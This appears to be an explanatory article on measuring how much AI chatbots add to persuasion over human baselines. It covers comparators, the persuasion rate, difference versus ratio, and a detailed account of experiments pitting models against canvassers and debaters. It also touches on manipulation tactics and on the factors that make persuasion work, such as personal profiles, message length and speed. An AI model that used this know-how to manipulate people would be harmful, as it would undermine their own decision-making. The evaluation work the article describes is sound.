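# Human baselines for measuring how much AI adds to persuasion and influence

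## What uplift means and why it needs a human baseline

Persuasion is communication meant to change what someone believes or does. Campaigns, advertisers, charities, health agencies and swindlers all depend on it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also persuade. In many experiments, a few minutes of text conversation with a chatbot has shifted people's opinions on policy. Governments and AI developers therefore want to know how much these systems add to someone's ability to persuade others. This added amount is usually called uplift.

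The size of a chatbot's effect does not by itself show how much AI adds to persuasion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran an experiment with 5,198 people on immigration policy. Some participants talked with a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges. Their support for policies of this kind rose by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, compared with people who watched an unrelated video. Another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he backed the policy. Their support rose by 0.349 points, and the difference between the two effects was well within chance. An advocate who already had the video would have gained almost nothing, per person reached, by switching to the chatbot.

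Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with an AI system and what the same actor would have achieved without it. Nobody observes the second outcome directly, because the actor did have the system. In persuasion, that outcome is the counterfactual human baseline, meaning the effect that people would have had on the same audience if the AI system had not been available. A study has to substitute something concrete for it, a particular person, message or organisation, and that substitute is the comparator. In the immigration experiment, the comparator was the teacher's video, and the control was the group shown the unrelated video, who received no persuasion on the topic. A study needs a control to measure how far either the chatbot or the teacher moved people, and a comparator to measure what the chatbot added. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier studies of persuasive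 chatbot conversations typically had no human or campaign comparison.

The word "control" can have a different meaning in other kinds of AI evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, describes uplift studies in which one group may use AI tools and a "control" group has only basic internet access. That control group attempts the task without AI, so it serves the same purpose as the comparator in a persuasion study.

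The word "uplift" has no settled definition either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organisations use it in contradictory ways: the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) applies it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. The paper also notes that "uplift" implies improvement, while the neutral statistical term "treatment effect" does not. For persuasion, it seems better to let uplift be zero or negative. In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, for example, ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds moved opinion 0.059 scale points further than a newer chatbot did.

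### Persuasion and manipulation

Much of the public worry is about manipulation, which is narrower than persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), where many evaluators start, defines persuasion as influence that a person could in theory resist, unlike coercion. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

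On this account, whether the means were fair is a separate question from whether the result was harmful. Manipulation does some harm in the process, even if the person ends up no worse off. Rational persuasion can lead to a harmful result even though the means are fair. For example, someone may use good arguments to persuade a parent to serve a child a nutritious meal, when neither the persuader nor the parent knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

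El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. The manipulator here is human, so to claim that an AI system adds to manipulation, an evaluator would have to look for the same tactics in what the human comparator says.

An attitude scale cannot distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, because it records only how far people moved. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both how often the model used manipulative cues and how far participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict the amount of change. They called the second measure "persuasive"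 rather than "manipulative" efficacy because honest argument may have produced part of the change. For the same reason, nearly every uplift figure in this field should be read as measuring persuasion as a whole, unless someone has examined the messages themselves.

### Measuring an effect

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure clearly. In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as the control, a chatbot discussing a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the proposal again.

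Random assignment matters most because it makes the groups alike, apart from chance, in everything except the conversation, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the conversation. The first rating makes the estimate more precise, because people's final opinions depend heavily on their initial ones and the analysis can adjust for that. The control group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as drift from answering the same question twice. The effect is the shift in the persuaded group minus the shift in the control group.

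Measured this way, ordinary crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 12.9. The uplift is therefore about 8.2 points over the crowd workers and about 4.6 over the debaters. Both comparisons use the same AI, participant pool and control.

Effects reported in percentage points can measure different things. The figures just given are shifts in average attitude on a 0–100 scale. Chen and colleagues also report an effect of about 13 percentage points, for both their chatbot and their human video, but theirs is a rise in the share of people who supported in-state tuition. The two 13-point figures are not directly comparable, because even a slight shift in one person's attitude moves the average, while the share rises only when someone crosses from not supporting the policy to supporting it. The rise in the share therefore depends on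 how many people were already close to that threshold.

What the control group saw also affects how to interpret the results. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, people in the control condition read information cards selected to favour one option. That design is reasonable for their purpose, but a one-sided card is itself an attempt to persuade, like a leaflet. The effects they report are therefore closer to uplift over a leaflet than to a total effect, and they don't show how the model would compare with a person.

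### Why ratings of persuasiveness are a poor substitute

Such experiments are slow and expensive. It is cheaper to show people a message and ask how persuasive it seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for doing roughly this when it assessed its o1 model in 2024. The company based its "medium risk" classification for persuasion mainly on raters' impressions, with no experimental evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

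People are bad at judging which messages will persuade, including people who make a living from it. Joshua Kalla of Yale and three colleagues at Berkeley compared people's predictions of which of 172 political messages would persuade with the actual results. Both political practitioners and laypeople did barely better than chance, according to AlphaGalileo's news release on the work, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that ratings may also overstate persuasive success, because respondents give socially desirable answers or are reacting to a hypothetical. Impressions of the speaker are not much more reliable. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which varying a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed participants' trust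 and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that positive views of a message are often associated with its power to persuade, but that better views need not bring attitude change. Even if the people who rate any given message highly are also the people who move most, that correlation doesn't show which of two messages moves the audience more. Message A could earn an average rating of 70 and shift opinion by 3 points, while message B earns 60 and shifts it by 5, and within each audience the people who rated the message highly could still be the ones who moved most.

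Ratings are least useful for comparing two sources of messages, which is what an uplift estimate does. They are even more suspect when one source is a language model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists superficial fluency and verbosity among the ways AI can raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. A rater may well judge polished prose persuasive even though it doesn't change their own opinion.

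### The persuasion rate

Percentage-point effects from different settings are hard to compare, because a message cannot change people who never receive it or who already agree. Economists have a measure that corrects for both. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, use it wherever they can. The persuasion rate is the share of those reached, and not already convinced, whom a message changes:

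f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here y is the share of a group that takes the action being measured (such as voting, buying or donating), and e is the share that receives the message. T marks the group the sender targeted, and C marks the control group. The last term, y0, is the share that would have acted without any message. If y0 is unknown, the control group's yC is used instead.

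The formula follows from assuming that exposure is random and that the message converts a fixed fraction of the unconvinced people it reaches. The share who act in any group is then y0 plus that fraction times e times (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's share from the targeted group's and solving for the fraction gives the formula.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow illustrate the persuasion rate with an imaginary mailing that urges people to vote. Turnout is one percentage point higher in the targeted group than in the control group, but only 10 percent of the targeted group received the mailer, and 80 percent would have voted anyway. In a targeted group of 1,000, 100 people received the mailer, and 20 of them would not otherwise have voted. The one-point difference is 10 extra voters, so the mailer persuaded 10 of the 20 people it could have persuaded, a rate of 50 percent.

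They compare this with a real experiment from the 1920s in which a reminder card raised voter registration from 33 to 42 percent. If everyone in the targeted group received the card, the persuasion rate is 9 divided by 67, or 13.4 percent. The nine-point effect has the lower persuasion rate.

The measure needs a yes-or-no outcome, so researchers must first convert a 0–100 attitude score to "agrees" or "does not agree", which loses information. When they do not know how many people received a message, they often assume that everyone did, which makes the result a lower bound. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* argues that the formula as commonly applied generally does not recover the true causal rate and often overstates it. That rate is the chance that someone who would not have acted without the message acts with it.

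### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Once an evaluator has an AI effect and a human effect, both against the same control and in the same units, they can express the uplift as a difference or a ratio, the two usual methods. The difference is the AI effect minus the human effect, so 0 means no uplift. The ratio is the AI effect divided by the human effect, so 1 means no uplift.

They can differ on which case is worse. The numbers below are invented, and each effect is a rise in the share of people who agree or act.

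| Invented case | Human effect | AI effect | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about a tax proposal | 10 points | 15 points | 5 points | 1.5 |
| Appeal to sign a petition | 1 point | 3 points | 2 points | 3 |

The tax conversation is the greater concern when uplift is measured as a difference, and the petition is when it is measured as a ratio. If each campaign reaches a million people, the AI system wins 50,000 more supporters for the tax proposal than a human campaign would, but only 20,000 more signatures for the petition. To match the AI, a human campaign would have to reach 1.5 million people on tax and 3 million on the petition, assuming the effect per person holds up at that scale. Both rankings are valid because the difference is more useful for judging how many minds change, while the ratio is more useful for judging how much human labour the system replaces.

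A ratio reported alone is easy to overinterpret. Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. Participants had a £1 bonus to give away or keep. Relative to the control, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7, a difference of about 15 pence before rounding. When the human effect is close to zero, small errors can also change the ratio greatly, and when it is zero or negative, the ratio has no useful meaning. Reporting both underlying effects is safest because readers can then calculate either the ratio or the difference.

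### Why the added effect matters

Tests of AI systems for dangerous capabilities usually inform a decision about whether to release a model or add safeguards, and some developers' safety frameworks tie that decision to a threshold. Withholding a model can prevent only the harm that would not have happened without it, whereas a total effect also includes persuasion that people could have managed with a video and a mailing list. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the relevant quantity marginal risk. For models whose weights anyone can download, they define it as the risk of misuse beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation and scams, and found that past studies mostly had not assessed marginal risk clearly. In *A Methodology for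 Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), modellers first estimate the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimate what the models add. The added effect is not necessarily small. If the AI system reaches people whom no human persuader would have approached, the baseline for those people is zero and the whole effect is uplift.

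## Choosing the human comparator

In the debating experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's uplift over elite debaters was little more than half its uplift over crowd workers. The smaller uplift applies to an actor who could have hired elite debaters, and the larger to one who would otherwise have relied on ordinary volunteers. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the actor would have done without the system before recruiting anyone.

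### Four counterfactuals

In the formulas below, E( ) is the effect of whatever stands in the brackets, on the same audience and against the same control.

An AI system may replace a human persuader. A fundraising firm might dismiss its canvassers, or a fraud ring might stop paying people to write to victims, and a chatbot takes over the conversations:

uplift = E(AI alone) − E(human alone)

Contests between chatbots and people measure this quantity. It fits actors who already have persuaders and want better or cheaper ones.

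The system may instead assist a human who goes on doing the persuading, such as a consultant who drafts with a chatbot or a propagandist who writes in a foreign language with its help:

uplift = E(human with AI) − E(human alone)

To measure how much an AI system adds to human persuasion, an evaluator randomly gives some persuaders access to it and withholds it from others. A contest between AI and humans cannot measure this, because a person using the model may reject its good suggestions or catch its mistakes, and so persuade less or more effectively than the model alone.

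Sometimes nobody would have tried to persuade these people at all, because a paid conversation with each of them costs too much. The baseline is then zero:

uplift = E(AI alone) − 0

A baseline of zero assumes that no one would otherwise have tried to persuade these people. It fits mass persuasion by actors with little money, and chatbots that sway people who only came to ask a question. The evaluator still has to justify that assumption, because a campaign that would never have phoned a group of voters might have sent them a leaflet.

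Finally, a new model may replace an older one already in use:

uplift = E(new model) − E(old model)

When a developer is deciding whether to release a model and the people it worries about already have an earlier one, the relevant comparison is between the two models. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model in stages and had 835 Americans read either a neutral text or arguments from one of the trained versions or from GPT-4. A version trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than its predecessor, which had been trained only on conspiracy material. A further stage of training had no measurable additional effect. The experiment had no human persuader, so it can rank the training methods but cannot show how any of the models compares with a person.

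Comparing models only with other models has a further danger, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls "ratcheting". If each of five releases moves opinion one point further than the last, every comparison shows an uplift of one point, yet the fifth release is five points above the starting model. The uplift over a human is the sum of two parts:

E(new model) − E(human) = [E(new model) − E(old model)] + [E(old model) − E(human)]

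A release report that gives only the first bracket can look reassuring while the second is already large.

An invented example shows how much the choice of human comparator matters. A residents' group campaigns for a new tram line and measures the share of people who support it, relative to a control group. Its canvassers hold text conversations with 10,000 residents. The group does not contact another 40,000 because they live too far from the line.

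| Invented case | With the AI system | Without it | Uplift | People reached | Extra supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the canvassers | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points | 10,000 | 200 |
| AI drafts replies for the canvassers | 5 points | 4 points | 1 point | 10,000 | 100 |
| AI talks to the residents the group would have skipped | 3 points | 0 points | 3 points | 40,000 | 1,200 |
| New model replaces an older one that had taken over from the canvassers | 6 points | 5 points | 1 point | 10,000 | 100 |

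The same model adds anywhere from 100 to 1,200 supporters. The largest gain comes from the residents it persuades least well, because nobody else was talking to them. But the 1,200 holds only if no other tool would have made those conversations worthwhile. If the older model would have reached the same 40,000 people and moved them by 2.5 points, the new model adds half a point, or 200 supporters. The developer of the new model should use 200 when deciding on a release, but a government that wants to know how chatbots in general have affected local campaigning should use 1,200.

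### From crowd workers to whole organisations

When the baseline is a human effect, the evaluator must decide how capable the humans should be. Crowd workers are the easiest to recruit. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 132 of them through Prolific, an online panel. Crowd workers represent members of the public persuading without preparation. They aren't selected or trained for the task, and they lack most of the reasons a real persuader has to care about the result. Uplift over crowd workers therefore helps estimate how much AI would add for a lone amateur, but is of little use for estimating what it would add for a political party.

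Amateurs selected for skill are a harder test for the AI. The same researchers ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 crowd workers held 9,475 conversations, then invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The tournament selects people for the skill the study measures, which selecting by CV cannot do. However, this baseline leaves out professional training and the material a professional would bring.

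Trained experts may have skills suited to a slightly different task. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and had competed for an average of 8.9 years. They excel at winning policy arguments with facts, but the arguments that persuade a debating judge may not persuade an undecided voter. Professional canvassers do work closer to the real task, although people can't hear or see them in a text chat. Neither group had a research department or a tested script to draw on.

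A finished professional product, such as an advertisement or a consultant's text, contains the work of a whole team, but people cannot raise objections and get replies as they can in a conversation. The baseline also depends heavily on which product the evaluator picks. *What's at stake in political messaging?*, a thesis based on large online survey experiments, found that real campaign messages have minimal effects on average, but that one message may be many times more effective than another with the same goal. An evaluator who happens to pick a weak advertisement will find a large uplift for almost any chatbot. It is safer to draw several products from a complete collection and state the rule for choosing them. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed one such collection, with 617 advertisements that 51 American campaigns had tested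 in 2018 and 2020.

A party or a state would use a whole organisation, with polling, contact lists, trusted messengers and the means to approach the same person repeatedly. Nearly every experiment leaves this out, because the evaluator would have to randomise organisations instead of individuals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that uplift to groups matters when the threat comes from a group or institution. Studies of individuals may overstate the uplift to an organisation that already employs specialists who do what the AI does for an amateur. They may understate it if the organisation has the data and staff to get more out of the model than any individual could.

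### What counts as skilled

Job titles and years of experience are weak evidence of persuasive skill. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), the prediction study mentioned earlier, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues found that practitioners did barely better than chance. The researchers collected messages that practitioners had used on 21 issues from sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. To estimate how well each message worked, they randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or to read none, then asked for their opinions. Separately, 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 laypeople predicted the results.

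Of the practitioners, 65% had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91% had helped to develop messages, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*. Yet AlphaGalileo reports that neither experience nor expertise on the issue improved their predictions. Their one advantage was that, unlike laypeople, they did not overestimate how persuadable the public was.

An evaluator who asks an experienced consultant for their best message may therefore get something close to a random draw from consultants' messages. Consultants may still write better than amateurs, since the study tested their judgement and not their writing. Practitioners had also already used all 172 messages, and they may have discarded the clearly weak ones beforehand, which would have made the rest harder to rank.

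In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, however, academics and behavioural science practitioners forecast the effects of seven messages promoting masks more accurately than laypeople did. All three groups, 1,034 people in total, overestimated the effects. Professional judgement may be more useful in some fields than in others, but seven messages is a small sample.

Campaigns can make up for poor intuition by testing their messages. Kalla recommends survey experiments like his own and notes that campaigns already run them. A realistic professional baseline is therefore a team that writes several messages, tests them and sends out the winner. The evaluator should measure the winner again on new people, because its lead in the first test was probably partly due to luck.

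### What to match and what to leave unmatched

If a difference between the AI and the humans in a study would also exist in real use, it is part of what the system adds, and the evaluator should keep it. The evaluator should remove differences that only the study's set-up creates.

The right comparison for uplift lets the AI write at full speed, because a campaign that deployed it would get that speed. In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. In a matched version, the researchers held the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The matched version helps explain where the advantage comes from, and it would be the better estimate for a channel that imposes human pace and length on everyone.

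The humans and the AI need not use the same medium, because restricting everyone to text can handicap the humans. If the campaign would otherwise have phoned people or shown them a video, the human comparator should do the same, as in the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues. Researchers also need to decide how to handle time, since humans and AI may use different amounts of it under the same limit. In the debating study, all conversations could run to ten turns, but those with coached debaters averaged 4.7 turns and those with the unconstrained AI averaged 6.5.

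Preparation and pay are part of elicitation, the effort spent on getting the best performance out of a model or a person. Hackenburg and colleagues report both in unusual detail:

| Human persuaders | Base pay per hour | Advance notice | Paid preparation | Live practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | £12 | none | none | none |
| Selected crowd workers | £24 | 4 days | none | 3 hours |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days | none | none |
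| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days | about 8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| The same debaters after coaching (running totals) | £30 | about 6 weeks | about 16 hours | 7 hours |

The canvassers earned the most per hour but had neither paid preparation nor practice. The debaters had both, and they also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue. A gap between the two groups would therefore reflect the study's set-up as well as their skill.

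Feedback was unequal at first. The model's prompt instructed it to supply information, the strategy earlier experiments had found most persuasive, while human persuaders did not learn how much they had changed anyone's attitude. The coaching corrected this by showing debaters the AI's prompt, the attitude change after each of their own conversations, and what the AI would have written in their place.

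Weak elicitation on either side biases the result in a predictable direction. Let h be the number of points by which the humans in the study fall short of what they would achieve for a real employer, and m the model's shortfall from what a real user would get out of it. Then:

measured uplift = real uplift + h − m

A comparison overstates the AI's danger if the human persuaders are bored and unprepared, and understates it if the AI is poorly prompted. Equal effort doesn't guarantee that h and m are equal, since an hour of prompt-writing and an hour of human practice may bring very different gains. The evaluator should aim to bring both the humans and the AI to the level that the actor in question would reach with each.

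Knowing the audience can matter as much as skill. Dalmiere and colleagues gave all their models a profile of each reader. They also describe a contest by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4, with personal information about its partners, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than humans who had no such information. That figure combines the effect of the model with the effect of the data. The comparison is appropriate if only a machine could use so many profiles, but not if a campaign would have given its human canvassers the same information.

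### When professionals already use AI

Human persuaders should also have the tools they would normally work with, which now include AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, so a baseline of humans without AI is increasingly out of date.

An unaided human baseline is also becoming hard to recreate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unsanctioned use of models among the threats to a control group. If a third of the supposedly unaided canvassers in the tram campaign secretly drafted with a chatbot, the measured baseline would rise from 4 points to about 4.3, and the uplift from replacing them would fall from 2 points to about 1.7. Even people who obey the rules can get AI help from search engines that show AI-written answers.

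A baseline without AI stays fixed, so it can show what AI as a whole has changed over time. A baseline of current practice shows what one more model would add today, but it rises as AI tools spread, so a small uplift may mean only that people already have earlier models. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, many capability thresholds in developers' policies refer to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether the human baseline is AI-assisted. Evaluators who can afford it should run both groups, and those who can't should at least state the baseline's date and the tools allowed.

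Using older material partly avoids the problem of AI-assisted human baselines. The advertisements from 2018 and 2020 predate ChatGPT, so no similar chatbot helped write them. But their arguments may be out of date, and the audience's knowledge of the issue may have changed.

### Citizens' deliberation as the comparator

The human comparator can be a deliberative process instead of a persuader. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public gives its views, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then gives its views again. Hewitt and colleagues regard the resulting change as a legitimate kind of influence that people can accept without first agreeing on which policy is right.

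The study used 65 proposals from four American polls between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. In the study, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six models for about ten minutes. Three quarters discussed their assigned topic, and the rest discussed travel as a control. Nobody instructed the models to persuade. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls (p = 0.02 for the general political questions and 0.01 for those on chatbots), and the control group showed no such pattern.

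On the political questions, which used a 0–10 scale, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 after deliberation but rose by 0.11 after talking with a chatbot, although the rise was not clearly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points after deliberation and hardly changed after the chatbot conversations.

*DeliberationBench* is useful for judging whether a chatbot's everyday influence resembles a kind that people already accept. It does not measure uplift, because a correlation compares the pattern of changes across questions and ignores their size. A model that moved everyone ten times as far in the same directions would score just as well. The human baseline also comes from different people in earlier years. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the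 most recent poll, and they expect many of the remaining questions to need new polls soon.

### What to report about a human baseline

Evaluators who follow a published checklist still have to choose the comparator themselves, but readers can see what they chose. Wei and colleagues (2025) wrote guidance on human baselines in AI evaluation, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes much of it in its reporting standard. The standard was written for chemical and biological tests, but most of its items also apply to persuasion.

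The standard requires a report to give the number and qualifications of the people in the human baseline. For full marks, the report must also explain how the evaluators recruited them and any bias this may have introduced. Describing participants as "experts" is not enough without stating their field and relevant experience. Citing Wei and colleagues, the standard adds that evaluators should ideally calculate in advance how many people they need, because small groups give noisy baselines.

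The report must give human scores. Full marks for results also require the uncertainty in those scores and any difference between the test the humans took and the test the model took. The report must also state how much time and which resources the humans had. Full marks for conditions also require the incentives, the time people typically spent and any sign of poor motivation.

A developer that uses no human baseline must explain why and offer another point of reference. The two main reasons the standard accepts are that a baseline is infeasible or that it would be uninformative, for instance because weaker models already score well above experts. Developers should be slow to give the second reason when measuring persuasion, because a chatbot's success against debaters in text conversations about British policy does not show what a skilled fraudster can achieve over the phone.

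*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard, which was then new, and found that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few altogether. A persuasion study also has to describe its audience, because the same canvasser will have a different effect on people who already lean towards a proposal than on people who oppose it.

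## Testing AI directly against skilled people

The cleanest way to measure uplift over a chosen human comparator is a head-to-head experiment. AI and human persuaders argue for the same positions during the same weeks, and participants are randomly assigned to one or the other. Evaluators then don't have to borrow a human effect from another study and assume that its audience was similar. The most thorough such comparison is probably by Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations, each with one of 295 human persuaders, an AI persuader or a neutral control chatbot.

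The paper has two versions. Press reports such as Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) are based on the June 2026 version. The revised version limits the claim in its title to "text-based dialogue", adds a follow-up survey, and gives different figures for charitable donations.

### Matching people as they arrive

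Because a live conversation needs both sides online at once, the researchers opened the study for four hours a day and had the human persuaders log in while the AI models were also available. Software assigned and matched each participant on arrival. The two sides took strict turns, and the participant could leave after the second turn. Four minutes of silence from either side ended the conversation.

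Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers did not ask them to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. Blinding participants keeps prejudice about machines out of the comparison, but it also means the result applies most directly to actors who would hide their use of AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. It is less clear whether this holds for a whole conversation with an AI that is identified as one.

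Live matching can bias the comparison because chatbots are always available and canvassers are not. Participants assigned to a human waited longer and were less likely to get a partner. If impatient participants gave up, the humans would have had a more patient audience than the AI. The researchers found that neither the waiting nor the failed matches altered the AI's lead. Between 3.5% and 5% of matched participants also left before giving a final rating, and in the first two experiments fewer left the AI and control conversations than the human ones. To account for this, the researchers calculated Lee bounds, which remove people from the group with fewer dropouts in the ways that most and least favour the AI. The AI stayed ahead even in the least favourable case.

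To keep AI-written text out of the human baseline, the platform disabled copying and pasting for everyone. Human persuaders also could not type while they waited for a reply. This prevents persuaders from secretly using a chatbot, but it also takes away the stock answers that campaign workers normally paste when they text with voters. The elite debaters had spent about eight hours researching their issues and still had to type out every fact afresh. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed the humans down. Some of the AI's measured lead may therefore come from the restrictions.

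The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attitude measure was the average of three ratings, each from 0 to 100. The analysis adjusted for the participant's starting attitude, the issue and the participant's number of previous conversations. It also allowed each persuader to have their own average effect. This matters when there are few persuaders. Only 19 canvassers held the 975 canvasser conversations about policy, so one ineffective canvasser would lower the results of about 50 conversations. Treating all 975 as independent would make the canvassers' average look more precise than it is.

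### Five groups of human persuaders

The AI was more persuasive than every group. The effects below are shifts in average attitude on the 0–100 scale, relative to the control, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Human persuaders | Persuaders | Conversations | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected crowd workers | 87 | 993 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
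| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 1,081 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

Low pay is an unlikely explanation. Every group except the ordinary crowd workers competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The selected crowd workers and the debaters could also earn a bonus of £15 per conversation, scaled by how persuasive they were relative to the AI, and averaged £8 to £10. The canvassers didn't get this bonus but earned by far the most per hour.

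The tournament that produced the selected crowd workers ran for three weeks on the same platform, with a separate audience of 2,634 people. Contestants learned only whether they had advanced. The selected group beat ordinary crowd workers by 2.5 points, about 70% of the elite debaters' lead over the same workers, and the remaining 1.1-point gap could easily be due to chance. An evaluator who cannot recruit world champions could get most of the elite debaters' advantage by testing a thousand amateurs and keeping the best.

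Of the five groups, the canvassers are the closest to people who persuade for a living. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, yet the group did no better than the selected amateurs. However, the canvassers were working outside their usual conditions, because they had to persuade in writing and on policies the debaters had chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that other studies have found only a small advantage for video over text in political messaging, and no gain from attentive listening in video conversations. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since neither finding concerns trained canvassers on doorsteps.

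All the human persuaders were also strangers to their audience. The researchers note that messages from someone the recipient already knows can be unusually effective, and that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders the audience trusts. No group consisted of salespeople or politicians. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) distinguishes ordinary professionals from "peak" human ability, such as Bill Clinton's in face-to-face political discussion. The experiments tested working professionals and champions in a related skill, but not people at the peak of persuasion itself.

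A group average can hide an exceptional individual, so the researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 318 persuaders in the first two experiments. None was higher than the AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The estimation method pulls extreme individuals towards their group's average, which makes exceptional persuaders harder to find, so the researchers repeated the analysis without it. Three of the 318 then scored above the AI at the 5% significance level, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

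Coaching the debaters did not close their gap with the AI. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote messages that were 19% longer but improved on their earlier performance by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5). In an analysis that pools the first two experiments, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. Only about half of that drop came from the debaters improving, and the rest seems to have come from the AI doing slightly worse in the second experiment. The pooled analysis also puts the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters 1.4 points higher than the table does, so the choice of statistical model changes the estimate about as much as coaching did.

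The lead also varied with the audience, from 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement to 3.7 among those at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. A campaign that mostly talks to wavering supporters can therefore expect less uplift than the headline figures. Across the ten policy issues, the lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points.

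### Holding the AI to human length and speed

For the matched version of the AI in the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had to hold it to a debater's delay and length. The delay was simple to impose. Length was harder, because a model told to write about 51 words will often write 40 or 70. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, which pulled its running average back towards the debaters':

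today's target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the average length to match, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already collected. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. The method matches only the average length, so single messages can still run long.

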